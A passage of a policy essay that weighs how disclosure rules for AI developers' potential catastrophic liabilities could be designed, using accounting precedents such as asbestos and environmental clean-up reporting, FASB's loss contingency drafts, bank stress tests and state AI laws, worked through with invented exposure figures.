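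SAB 92 explained how companies should apply FASB's rule on uncertain losses, without changing the rule itself. A company had to show the clean-up cost and the expected insurance money separately. If it could estimate a range for the cost, it had to accrue at least the bottom of that range rather than wait for a precise figure. The SEC staff also expected it to use what it knew about similar sites.

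The guidance left gaps. The GAO's *Environmental Liability*, a 1993 report by Congress's audit office, found that insurers did not disclose what environmental lawsuits might cost them. The SEC's rule for describing lawsuits set a 10% threshold and combined claims only if they were related, so an insurer with 50 unrelated claims, each worth 2% of its assets, could lose all its assets without any claim reaching the threshold. Years later, the Rose Foundation's *Gap in GAAP Report* argued that the SEC should make companies add up their environmental liabilities before deciding whether they were material, and use expected values instead of minimum estimates.

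It is hard to say how much disclosure improved, because a missing note can mean that a company is hiding a liability or that it doesn't have one. *Environmental Commitments and Liabilities of U.S. Corporations* (1994) reviewed the annual reports of 645 large companies and found that most disclosed nothing about the environment, but some may have had nothing to disclose. The US Environmental Protection Agency avoided this problem in a 1998 study, five years after SAB 92, by starting from its own enforcement files. It looked at companies facing penalties large enough that SEC rules required disclosure, and found that 74% had not disclosed them properly.

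Share prices partly reflected liabilities that companies had not disclosed. In *Estimation and Market Valuation of Environmental Liabilities Relating to Superfund Sites*, Mary Barth and Maureen McNichols (1994) used the Environmental Protection Agency's public records to estimate what companies would have to pay, whether or not they had disclosed it. They found that investors valued the companies as if they owed more than their balance sheets showed. Investors could do this because the government published which companies it held responsible for which sites, but nobody publishes a comparable list for AI models.

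### Asbestos

Companies badly underestimated their asbestos liabilities even though the harm had already happened. Asbestos diseases typically appear 20 to 40 years after breathing in the fibres. By 1980 the injured workers had already been exposed, so their illnesses met the timing test that excludes Exposure C. Companies still recorded little for workers who had not yet sued, saying they could not estimate how many would.

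Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, eventually asked epidemiologists to do so. They predicted at least 50,000 more lawsuits. At about $40,000 each, the cost would be

50,000 × $40,000 = $2 billion

The company's net assets were about $1.1 billion. Once it had a usable estimate of the liability, accounting rules required it to recognise the liability, which would have made it insolvent on paper. In August 1982 it filed for bankruptcy, although it was still profitable and had plenty of cash. Critics accused it of using the accounting rule as an excuse to escape the lawsuits, much as D'Souza later accused employers of using SFAS 106. But bankruptcy also helped people who were not ill yet, because the court set up a trust for future victims. Without the trust, earlier claimants might have taken all the money.

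Even the $2 billion was far too low. The trust has received around a million claims and paid out about $5 billion, even though for much of its existence it has paid only 5% to 10% of each claim's agreed value.

Owens Corning, which made insulation, came to the problem later and had much more information. It still had to raise its estimate repeatedly:

| Year | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
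| 1996 | Charge for claims expected after 1999 | $875 million |
| 1998 | Further charge | $1.4 billion |
| 2000 | Further charge, followed by bankruptcy | $1 billion |
| 2005 | A judge estimates the company's remaining asbestos liability | $7 billion |

The three charges come to about $3.3 billion, less than half of the judge's figure. Insurers specialize in estimating losses, but they did not do much better. In 2001, the rating agency A.M. Best estimated the US insurance industry's eventual asbestos losses at $65 billion, and by 2017 it had raised the estimate to $100 billion.

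Epidemiologists could forecast cancer deaths from asbestos fairly well. The number of legal claims was harder to predict, because lawyers began to file claims for people with mild symptoms or none, and to sue companies that had only used asbestos in a product. Past settlements also encouraged new claims. Claims against an AI developer could easily grow in a similar way after its first defeat in court, so the 20,000 routine claims in Exposure A may be less predictable than the invented figures suggest.

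### FASB's attempt to widen disclosure of lawsuits

By 2007 investors were complaining that companies gave too little warning of losses from lawsuits, and FASB decided to revise its rule. In June 2008 it published a draft that would have made companies disclose the amount a plaintiff demanded or, if the plaintiff stated no amount, their best estimate of the most they could lose. They would also have had to disclose a remote loss if the case would probably end within a year and could severely damage the business. Public companies would have had to publish a table of changes in their accruals.

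The reaction was hostile enough for FASB to start again. *FASB Issues Revised Exposure Draft on Accounting for Loss Contingencies* (2010), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the July 2010 draft addressed some of the objections. The draft no longer asked companies to predict how a case would end, and it put more emphasis on facts that were already public, such as the damages a plaintiff's expert had calculated. It still required companies to describe severe but remote claims and to provide the table of accruals. FASB received more than 300 comment letters, according to Mondaq's *FASB Delays Changes to Disclosures Related to Loss Contingencies*. The law firm Reed Smith (2012) quotes FASB's staff describing the response to both drafts as "overwhelming opposition". On 9 July 2012 the board voted 5 to 2 to drop the project, according to Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies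 Disclosure Project from its Agenda* (2012).

Opponents mainly argued that a published estimate would help the other side in a lawsuit. In Exposure B, the invented developer's large lawsuit, the developer thinks it has a 40% chance of losing an average of $2.5 billion, so it values the case at $1 billion. If the plaintiffs privately think their chance of winning is only 20%, they value it at $0.5 billion and might settle for about that much. After reading the developer's accounts, they would want at least $1 billion. The shareholders whom the disclosure was supposed to protect would bear the extra $0.5 billion.

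A related worry is the loss of legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. A company's estimate normally rests on its lawyers' opinion, and if it shows that opinion to an auditor, a court may decide that it is no longer confidential. For this reason, US lawyers have followed a policy since 1975 of telling auditors very little about a client's chances. Courts disagree about the extent of the risk. The manufacturer Textron had written down its percentage chance of losing various tax disputes to calculate its accruals, and the tax authority wanted to see those percentages. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the legal protection for lawyers' trial preparation did not cover them. A year later, another appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing a similar analysis to its auditor.

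Supporters of disclosure reply that a company can publish one total for many cases. If a developer faces 200 lawsuits, no single plaintiff learns much from the total, but with only three lawsuits the total offers little protection. The company could also wait until a case is over to publish this year's estimate for it. Readers could then see how accurate the company's earlier estimates were, but they would get no warning about that particular case. The rule can also include an exemption like the one in IAS 37. The 2008 draft let companies leave out some prejudicial details in rare cases.

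FASB gave up partly because it thought the SEC was solving the problem by other means. Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012) lists improved disclosure among the board's reasons. The SEC's staff had been pressing companies to apply the existing rule properly, and several large banks had started to publish a single range for all the losses they considered reasonably possible. Plaintiffs do not seem to have gained much from these aggregate ranges.

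Disclosure did not always help readers much. In mid-2013 JPMorgan Chase estimated that it could lose up to $6.8 billion beyond what it had already accrued. Over the next three months it recorded legal costs of $9.15 billion, mostly to add to its reserves. The $6.8 billion figure covered only cases whose losses the bank thought it could estimate, so the additional losses could exceed it.

Academic studies of lawsuits that ended in large losses, such as *Are Revisions to SFAS No. 5 Needed?* (Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer, 2010), have also found that companies often gave no estimate beforehand. This supports the investors' complaint, but these studies cover only cases that companies lost. A company that correctly put its chance of losing at 30% could still lose. To find out whether companies are too optimistic, researchers would also need the estimates for cases that companies won, and companies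 rarely publish those.

### The climate rule that never took effect

The SEC's climate rule came closer to Exposure C than the others, because it dealt partly with damage that had not happened yet. The agency adopted it on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the rule would have required companies to describe climate risks that were reasonably likely to have a material effect on them, and how their managers and boards dealt with those risks. It would also have required larger companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were material.

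Even this ambitious rule required numbers mainly about the past. In its audited notes, a company would have reported what storms, floods and other severe weather had cost it that year, once the total reached 1% of its pre-tax profit or, for some costs, 1% of its equity. A company with a pre-tax profit of $500 million would have had to report storm losses of $5 million. But if it owned a coastal factory that might flood in 2040, it could have described the danger in words, without publishing the probability and size of the loss.

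Opponents sued within weeks, and on 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule until the court ruled on it, which the court never did. After a change of government, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule, and that September the court put the case on hold until the agency decided what to do about the rule. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind it. Public pension managers objected that companies' climate disclosures gave them information they couldn't always get elsewhere (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The SEC does not appear to have made a final decision by early December 2026.

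The SEC now calls its climate disclosure rule a "dramatic overreach". It argues that Congress allowed it to require only information that is central to understanding a company's business and finances, and that it should not require information because some people want to use it to influence how companies behave. The second argument is a problem for supporters of an AI liability rule, since most of them want to use disclosure to influence developers. They could answer the first argument better than supporters of the climate rule could, because emissions mostly harm people outside the company, whereas expected liability is money that the company itself might owe. A requirement to publish expected harm, including the part that the developer would never pay for, would be much harder to defend against the first argument.

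Some climate disclosure continues without the SEC's climate rule. Companies must still report material climate risks under the SEC's general requirements, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). California's SB 253 goes further, setting a deadline of 10 August 2026 for many large companies doing business in the state to report emissions, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026). Because the law also covers companies headquartered in other states, a large state can bring about a good deal of disclosure when the federal government does nothing.

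### Whether companies reduce the risk or only the figure

Emissions rules provide some of the best evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies' plants with similar European plants whose owners did not have to publish. Emissions from the British companies' plants fell by about 8% relative to the others. The plants already had to report their emissions to regulators under the EU's carbon market, so the researchers did not have to rely on the annual reports.

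A study of American power stations found a similar reduction. From 2010 the US government published the emissions of individual plants above a certain size. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, estimated that the plants covered by the program cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned smaller plants outside the program shifted some of their emissions to them.

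Tax disputes are a more discouraging example. In 2010 the US tax authority began requiring large companies to list on their tax returns any uncertain tax positions for which they had recorded a reserve. A company could avoid listing a position by deciding that it needed no reserve. Erin Towery found in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* (2017) that companies then reported smaller reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. They seem to have taken the same risks and reported less of them. This is also the clearest sign that the objection about helping an opponent has some force, because companies changed their accounts once the tax authority was going to use them.

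The difference probably lies in what outsiders can measure. A power station's emissions come from instruments in its chimney, and a company that wants a lower figure has to burn less coal or burn it somewhere else. A tax reserve depends on the company's opinion of its own chances, which costs nothing to revise. The estimate for Exposure C is much more like the tax reserve. Starting from an expected liability of $0.2 billion a year, the invented developer could halve the reported figure in any of these ways:

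| What the developer does | Cost to the developer | Reported expected liability | Actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a safeguard that halves the probability | $0.3 billion a year | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Pays half of its net assets to shareholders | Less money to run the business | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Adopts a model that gives half the probability | Almost nothing | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |

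Of the three options, only the safeguard makes anyone safer and costs $0.3 billion a year. A reader who saw only the final figure could not tell which option the developer had chosen.

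## Forms a rule for AI developers could take

The form of a disclosure rule matters because a single total does not show how a developer arrived at it. A rule could require developers to add a note to their accounts, publish scenarios, record an accrual or report confidentially to a supervisor. It could instead require governments to report what an AI catastrophe would cost them.

### A note on severe losses

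The smallest change would be to make developers describe, in the notes to their financial statements, any liability that could cripple them, even if the chance is remote. FASB's abandoned 2010 draft would have done this for claims that someone had already made. It covered remote losses with a "severe impact", meaning a significant financially disruptive effect, according to Mondaq's *FASB Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements*. Cooley's *FASB Meeting on Statement No. 5, Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* explains that the draft left companies to judge which losses qualified. A rule for AI would also have to cover Exposure C, the invented developer's $400 billion catastrophe.

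FASB could also extend ASC 275, which covers companies that rely heavily on one customer, supplier or product. Such a company must disclose that reliance if it is at least reasonably possible that an event will occur that could severely disrupt the company within a year. If FASB removed the "reasonably possible" test for developers whose potential liabilities all depend on one model, the standard could cover them too.

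The note on C could be two sentences long. The developer would state that one of its models could cause damages larger than its net assets of $80 billion, that the chance is remote, and that it has no insurance against such damages. Its auditor could check the net assets and the lack of insurance. Shareholders would learn that a single event could bankrupt the company. But every developer of a capable model could publish the same two sentences, so the note would not help a lender choose between them.

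### Published scenarios

Alternatively, developers could describe several catastrophes and, for each one, disclose the range of possible losses, the insurance they hold and the assets they could use to pay. Bank stress tests are a precedent. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession and publishes the results for each bank. In 2024 it projected that 31 banks would lose a total of $685 billion and still have more than the minimum capital. The test avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

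Suppose the invented developer has since bought $0.3 billion of insurance. Of its $80 billion in net assets, $20 billion is cash, and it could sell the rest for half its value in a crisis. One of its scenarios might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damages if courts hold the developer fully liable | $400 billion |
| Insurance | $0.3 billion |
| Cash | $20 billion |
| Proceeds from selling other assets | $30 billion |
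| Damages that victims could not collect | $349.7 billion |

This format addresses one of the ways a developer can make its expected liability look smaller. If the developer pays out its cash to shareholders, its expected liability falls, but the last row of the table rises by $20 billion. The format has two weaknesses. The table would not reflect a new safeguard unless the developer also gave a probability, and the developer chooses the scenarios.

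### An accrual for expected liability

Only an accrual would change reported profit and equity. The developer already recognises $100 million for Exposure A, the routine claims. It would add $1 billion for Exposure B, the lawsuit it has a 40% chance of losing, and $0.2 billion for Exposure C, reducing its net assets from $79.9 billion to $78.7 billion. Most of that reduction would come from an ordinary lawsuit, although the rule is meant to reveal the risk of a catastrophe.

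The accrual for C would also affect profit only in the first year, as long as no catastrophe occurred and the estimate didn't change. Each year, the developer would add the previous year's unused $0.2 billion back to profit and deduct $0.2 billion for the next year, so the two entries would cancel out. The developer could instead leave each year's $0.2 billion in place, but after 20 years it would have recorded only $4 billion, or 1% of the harm. In 2004, the IASB barred insurers from recording catastrophe provisions of this kind.

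The rule would also have to specify how far ahead to look. The expected liability for C is $0.2 billion over one year and about $2 billion over ten. No accounting principle gives a reason to prefer either period, since the developer owes nothing yet in either case. An accrual seems the weakest of the five designs for tail liability.

### Confidential reports to a supervisor

Insurers already write a report of roughly the right kind, called an "own risk and solvency assessment". US states generally require one each year from insurers with at least $500 million in annual premiums. The insurer describes its main risks, estimates its losses in normal and bad conditions, and shows whether its capital would last for the period of its business plan, usually several years. It chooses its own methods but has to explain them. State laws keep the report confidential and prevent plaintiffs from using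 it in court.

An AI developer could be much more open in such a report than in its accounts. It could tell the supervisor that it has a 40% chance of losing Exposure B without helping the plaintiffs, and it could describe how its safeguards fail without helping attackers. The supervisor could also compare developers and ask, for example, why one of them put the probability of a catastrophe at a tenth of what its competitors assumed.

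If developers reported only to a supervisor, the public would learn nothing, and the rule's effect would depend entirely on the supervisor. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them in time. Supervisors can at least order a bank or an insurer to hold more capital. Without a similar power over AI developers, they could do little about the liabilities reported to them.

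Even a capital rule as strict as the one for European insurers might not cover C. Those insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. C has a probability of 0.5% a year, or one in 200, but courts would hold the developer liable only half the time. The developer would have to pay once in 400 years on average, which is rarer than the standard covers.

### Governments reporting their own exposure

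The closest match to the EU's 2011 rule would require governments to publish what an AI catastrophe could cost them. A small part of that cost has a fixed limit, as a loan guarantee does. Under its terrorism insurance program, the US government pays 80% of insured losses above the insurers' deductibles, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. A terrorist attack carried out with an AI model's help could trigger these payments.

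The rest would be an estimate of what the government would feel obliged to pay. After C, the developer would pay $40 billion on average (a 50% chance of paying $80 billion), which leaves $360 billion. If the government covered half of that, the expected cost would be

0.5% × $180 billion = $0.9 billion a year

With six such developers, the figure would be $5.4 billion a year. The government wouldn't need to know whose model would cause the catastrophe, and its estimate would depend much less on how courts decide. The estimate could also include models from foreign developers and from developers with no money. Britain's National Risk Register, which grades the likelihood and impact of events such as pandemics, is a partial precedent, though it is not a budget document.

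A government report would not by itself make any developer more careful. It could even do harm by suggesting that the state expects to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, writes that firms worry less about a disaster if they expect a government bailout, and lists this "charity hazard" among the reasons they take too little care.

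### The designs compared

| Design | Who reports | What it counts | Period | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-loss note | Companies with audited accounts | Liabilities that could cripple the company | One year | Financial auditor |
| Published scenarios | Large developers | Harm, damages, insurance and assets | One to five years | Financial auditor and an outside safety evaluator |
| Accrual | Companies with audited accounts | Expected liability | Whatever the rule sets | Financial auditor |
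| Confidential report | Large developers | Every risk to solvency, with methods and evidence | The business plan | Supervisor |
| Government report | Finance ministries | Cost to the public budget | One year or more | Audit office or budget watchdog |

The next table shows what each design would reveal about the three exposures.

| Design | Exposure A | Exposure B | Exposure C |
|---|---|---|---|
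| Severe-loss note | $100 million, as now | $1 billion to $4 billion, as now | Could exceed net assets |
| Published scenarios | $100 million, as now | $1 billion to $4 billion, as now | $400 billion of harm, about $350 billion unpaid |
| Accrual | $100 million | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Confidential report | $100 million and the assumptions behind it | The range and the 40% chance of losing | 0.5% a year, $400 billion and the evidence |
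| Government report | Nothing | Nothing | $180 billion, or $0.9 billion a year |

The public would learn the most about C from published scenarios. These would also work well with a confidential report, because the public could see the size of the loss and who would pay, while the supervisor could test the probability.

### Risk reports that developers already owe

Several existing laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks, but not to estimate the potential losses in dollars. California's SB 53 covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, but they don't have to say whether damage above the $1 billion threshold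 could reach $2 billion or $400 billion. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is mostly similar to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must file a statement of who owns them. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce the ban, which would be a serious gap if developers had to publish estimates.

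The RAISE Act puts New York's Department of Financial Services in charge. The department already supervises insurers and reads their solvency assessments, so it would be a natural place for AI developers to send confidential reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, but nobody has tested whether the department could use it to demand estimates of financial loss.

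The EU comes closest to asking for a figure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most advanced models to write risk scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm. One of its example tables gives probability as a range of percentages and severity as a range of damage in euros, but a developer can instead write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The estimates cover harm to everyone, not the developer's liability, and they go to the EU's AI Office in confidence, according to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Making the euro range compulsory would give the Commission most of what it would get from a confidential report on expected harm, without a new law. However, the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

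The six companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors for their safety controls by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish. According to Mascellino, the auditors will report to a committee of each company's board. The accord does not require the auditors to estimate what a failure would cost.

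| Duty | Probability of harm | Loss in money | Who reads the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Optional | Only a $1 billion threshold | The public, in summary, and the state |
| RAISE Act | Optional | Only a $1 billion threshold | The public, in summary, and the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Compulsory, in words or numbers | Optional | The AI Office |
| White House accord | Optional | Optional | The board committee |

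### Who could impose a rule, and on whom

FASB could require a severe-loss note or an accrual from companies that use US accounting standards, and the IASB could do the same for most other countries. FASB is probably reluctant to do so after its 2010 draft failed. The SEC could order listed companies to publish scenarios, but this seems unlikely while it is trying to rescind its climate rule.

Legislators, unlike these bodies, can make a private company such as OpenAI publish information. SB 53 applies to both listed and private developers if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. American states also set separate accounting rules for insurers, so a state could in principle require a special balance sheet from AI developers, in addition to the one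 that shareholders see.

Congress might take this option away from the states. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and require audits of leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A later Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the November elections, though she thinks Congress could still pass a federal standard. A confidential report or a set of scenarios would fit easily into a bill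 that already requires audits.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to cover. SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so it still applies to a developer that publishes its weights. But only large developers, which the law defines partly by revenue, have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a laboratory that gives its model away may have almost no revenue. A threshold based on computing power would cover that laboratory, but such thresholds go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's threshold within a few years.

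A developer that withdraws a closed model from its servers can stop counting its risk, apart from harm already done. If people have downloaded an open-weight model, the risk continues for as long as they use it, so the developer would have to keep reporting on it even after withdrawing it. If the developer closed down, only the government's own estimate would still include the risk.

### How developers would respond

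A developer that chooses its own assumptions will be tempted to choose mild ones. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by using the same hypothetical recession for all the banks it tests. A supervisor could similarly tell every developer to assume that its model had helped to shut down a country's power grid for two weeks, and to state the total cost. The results would be comparable, but the scenario might leave out the most important risk. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. The next year, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates had risen sharply, though it had not yet had to take the test. British regulators also require banks and insurers to assume that they have failed and work out what could have caused it. An AI developer given the same task would have to describe a catastrophe severe enough to make it fail, but it could still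 call that catastrophe implausible.

Standard wording is a familiar problem in risk disclosures. In 2020 the SEC told companies to put generic risks under a separate heading and to add a summary of at most two pages if their risk factors ran to more than 15 pages. Anthropic's risk factors still ran to 93 pages in 2026. A form with compulsory boxes for the loss, the insurance and the available assets would work better, since an empty box is easy to spot. A developer could still enter a range too wide to be useful, such as a probability between 0% and 10%. A supervisor could demand a narrower range, but then the developer would have to claim more confidence than it has.

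A more worrying response would be to stop looking for risks, since a developer that never tests whether its model can help build a weapon has no alarming result to report. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that firms may learn less about the risks of their products when disclosure is mandatory than when it is voluntary, because under a voluntary system they can investigate and keep quiet about unwelcome results. The difference disappears under strict liability if the firm has enough money to pay for the harm its product causes, because it must pay whether or not it disclosed the risk.

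The EU's code deals with this by requiring tests and giving outside evaluators access to the models. A rule could also set a high default. If a developer that had not tested its model had to assume a 5% annual probability of C, it would report an expected liability of $2 billion instead of $0.2 billion, which would give it a reason to run the tests. But nobody can say why the default should be 5% rather than 1%. The developer would also know which tests it was likely to pass.

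It could also move the risk elsewhere. Suppose it transfers its most dangerous model to a subsidiary with assets of $1 billion. If courts let victims sue only the subsidiary, the expected liability for C falls by a factor of 80:

0.005 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $2.5 million a year

A rule could count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, and make the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts. This would not work for an independent start-up that a large company finances and supplies with computing power but doesn't control. A developer could also reduce the liability it reports by making its customers promise to pay for any misuse. To prevent this, the rule could require developers to report the liability before subtracting what others have promised to pay, as the SEC's staff required for polluted land. The customer might then report the same liability, and anyone adding up the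 two reports would count it twice.

Publishing some information would help attackers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers black out details to protect public safety if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An attacker would learn little from a dollar total, so developers should rarely need to hide it. The scenarios behind it are more sensitive, particularly if they explain which safeguards fail. A supervisor could read the full version and overrule unnecessary deletions, but would need staff who understand the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU chapter, the lead drafters call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

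### When investors, lenders and insurers would act

Investors use scenario figures if they learn something new from them. In 2009 the US government tested 19 large banks and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani et al., 2010) found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The share prices of banks with larger gaps did worse than expected. But those banks had to fill their gaps within months, which was expensive for shareholders. An AI developer would not have to fill a gap of $350 billion, so disclosing one might hardly move its share price.

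Shareholders of the invented developer also have little to fear from C in an ordinary year. They can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the chance of losing all of it is 0.25% a year. Someone with $10,000 in the company would have an expected loss of $25 a year. An investor who hopes the shares will double would probably ignore that loss, and might prefer the developer to release its next model sooner.

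An index fund has better reasons to care, because it also owns shares in the companies that the catastrophe would damage. A fund that held 5% of every listed company would lose $4 billion if the developer went bankrupt. If half of the $400 billion in harm fell on other listed companies, it would lose another $10 billion. A report on the developer's liability would omit that larger loss, while a scenario that gave the total harm would include it. The fund could then vote for directors who take the risk seriously, though this would achieve little at some developers, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

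Lenders gain nothing extra if the company does very well, so they focus more on the risk of bankruptcy. On a $10 billion loan without collateral, a 0.25% annual chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $25 million a year, so the lender would want about a quarter of a percentage point more interest. At 2.5%, the top of the range for C, it would want 2.5 points more, which is enough to make a safeguard worth buying if it convinced the lender that the risk had fallen. An accrual, unlike a note, could also push the developer past the limits in its loan agreements.

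Lenders can protect themselves without making anyone safer. If they take the developer's data centers as collateral, they are paid before the victims. The developer then pays less interest, and less money remains for compensation. Lenders may also expect the government to rescue the developer. In a 1996 study of US bank bonds, Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu found that interest rates reflected the risks of individual banks only after investors became less confident that the government would protect them. If lenders believed that a leading AI developer was too important to fail, they would have little reason to read the scenarios it disclosed.

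Insurers depend less on publication, because they can question a developer before selling it a policy. Common scenarios would still help an insurer whose customers all use the same model, since it could add up what it would owe them after a single failure. Trout argues that insurers could do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers stop buying a product that injures them, but the victims of C may never have used the model. He also cites cases in which insurers underpriced their policies to win business, or even encouraged customers to hide information. He thinks a specialised insurer would be best, ideally one owned jointly by the leading developers, but does not expect one to appear unless governments require developers to buy cover. Without one, ordinary insurers would most likely respond to an alarming figure for C by excluding C from their policies. This would put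 some pressure on the developer but leave victims with less money to collect.
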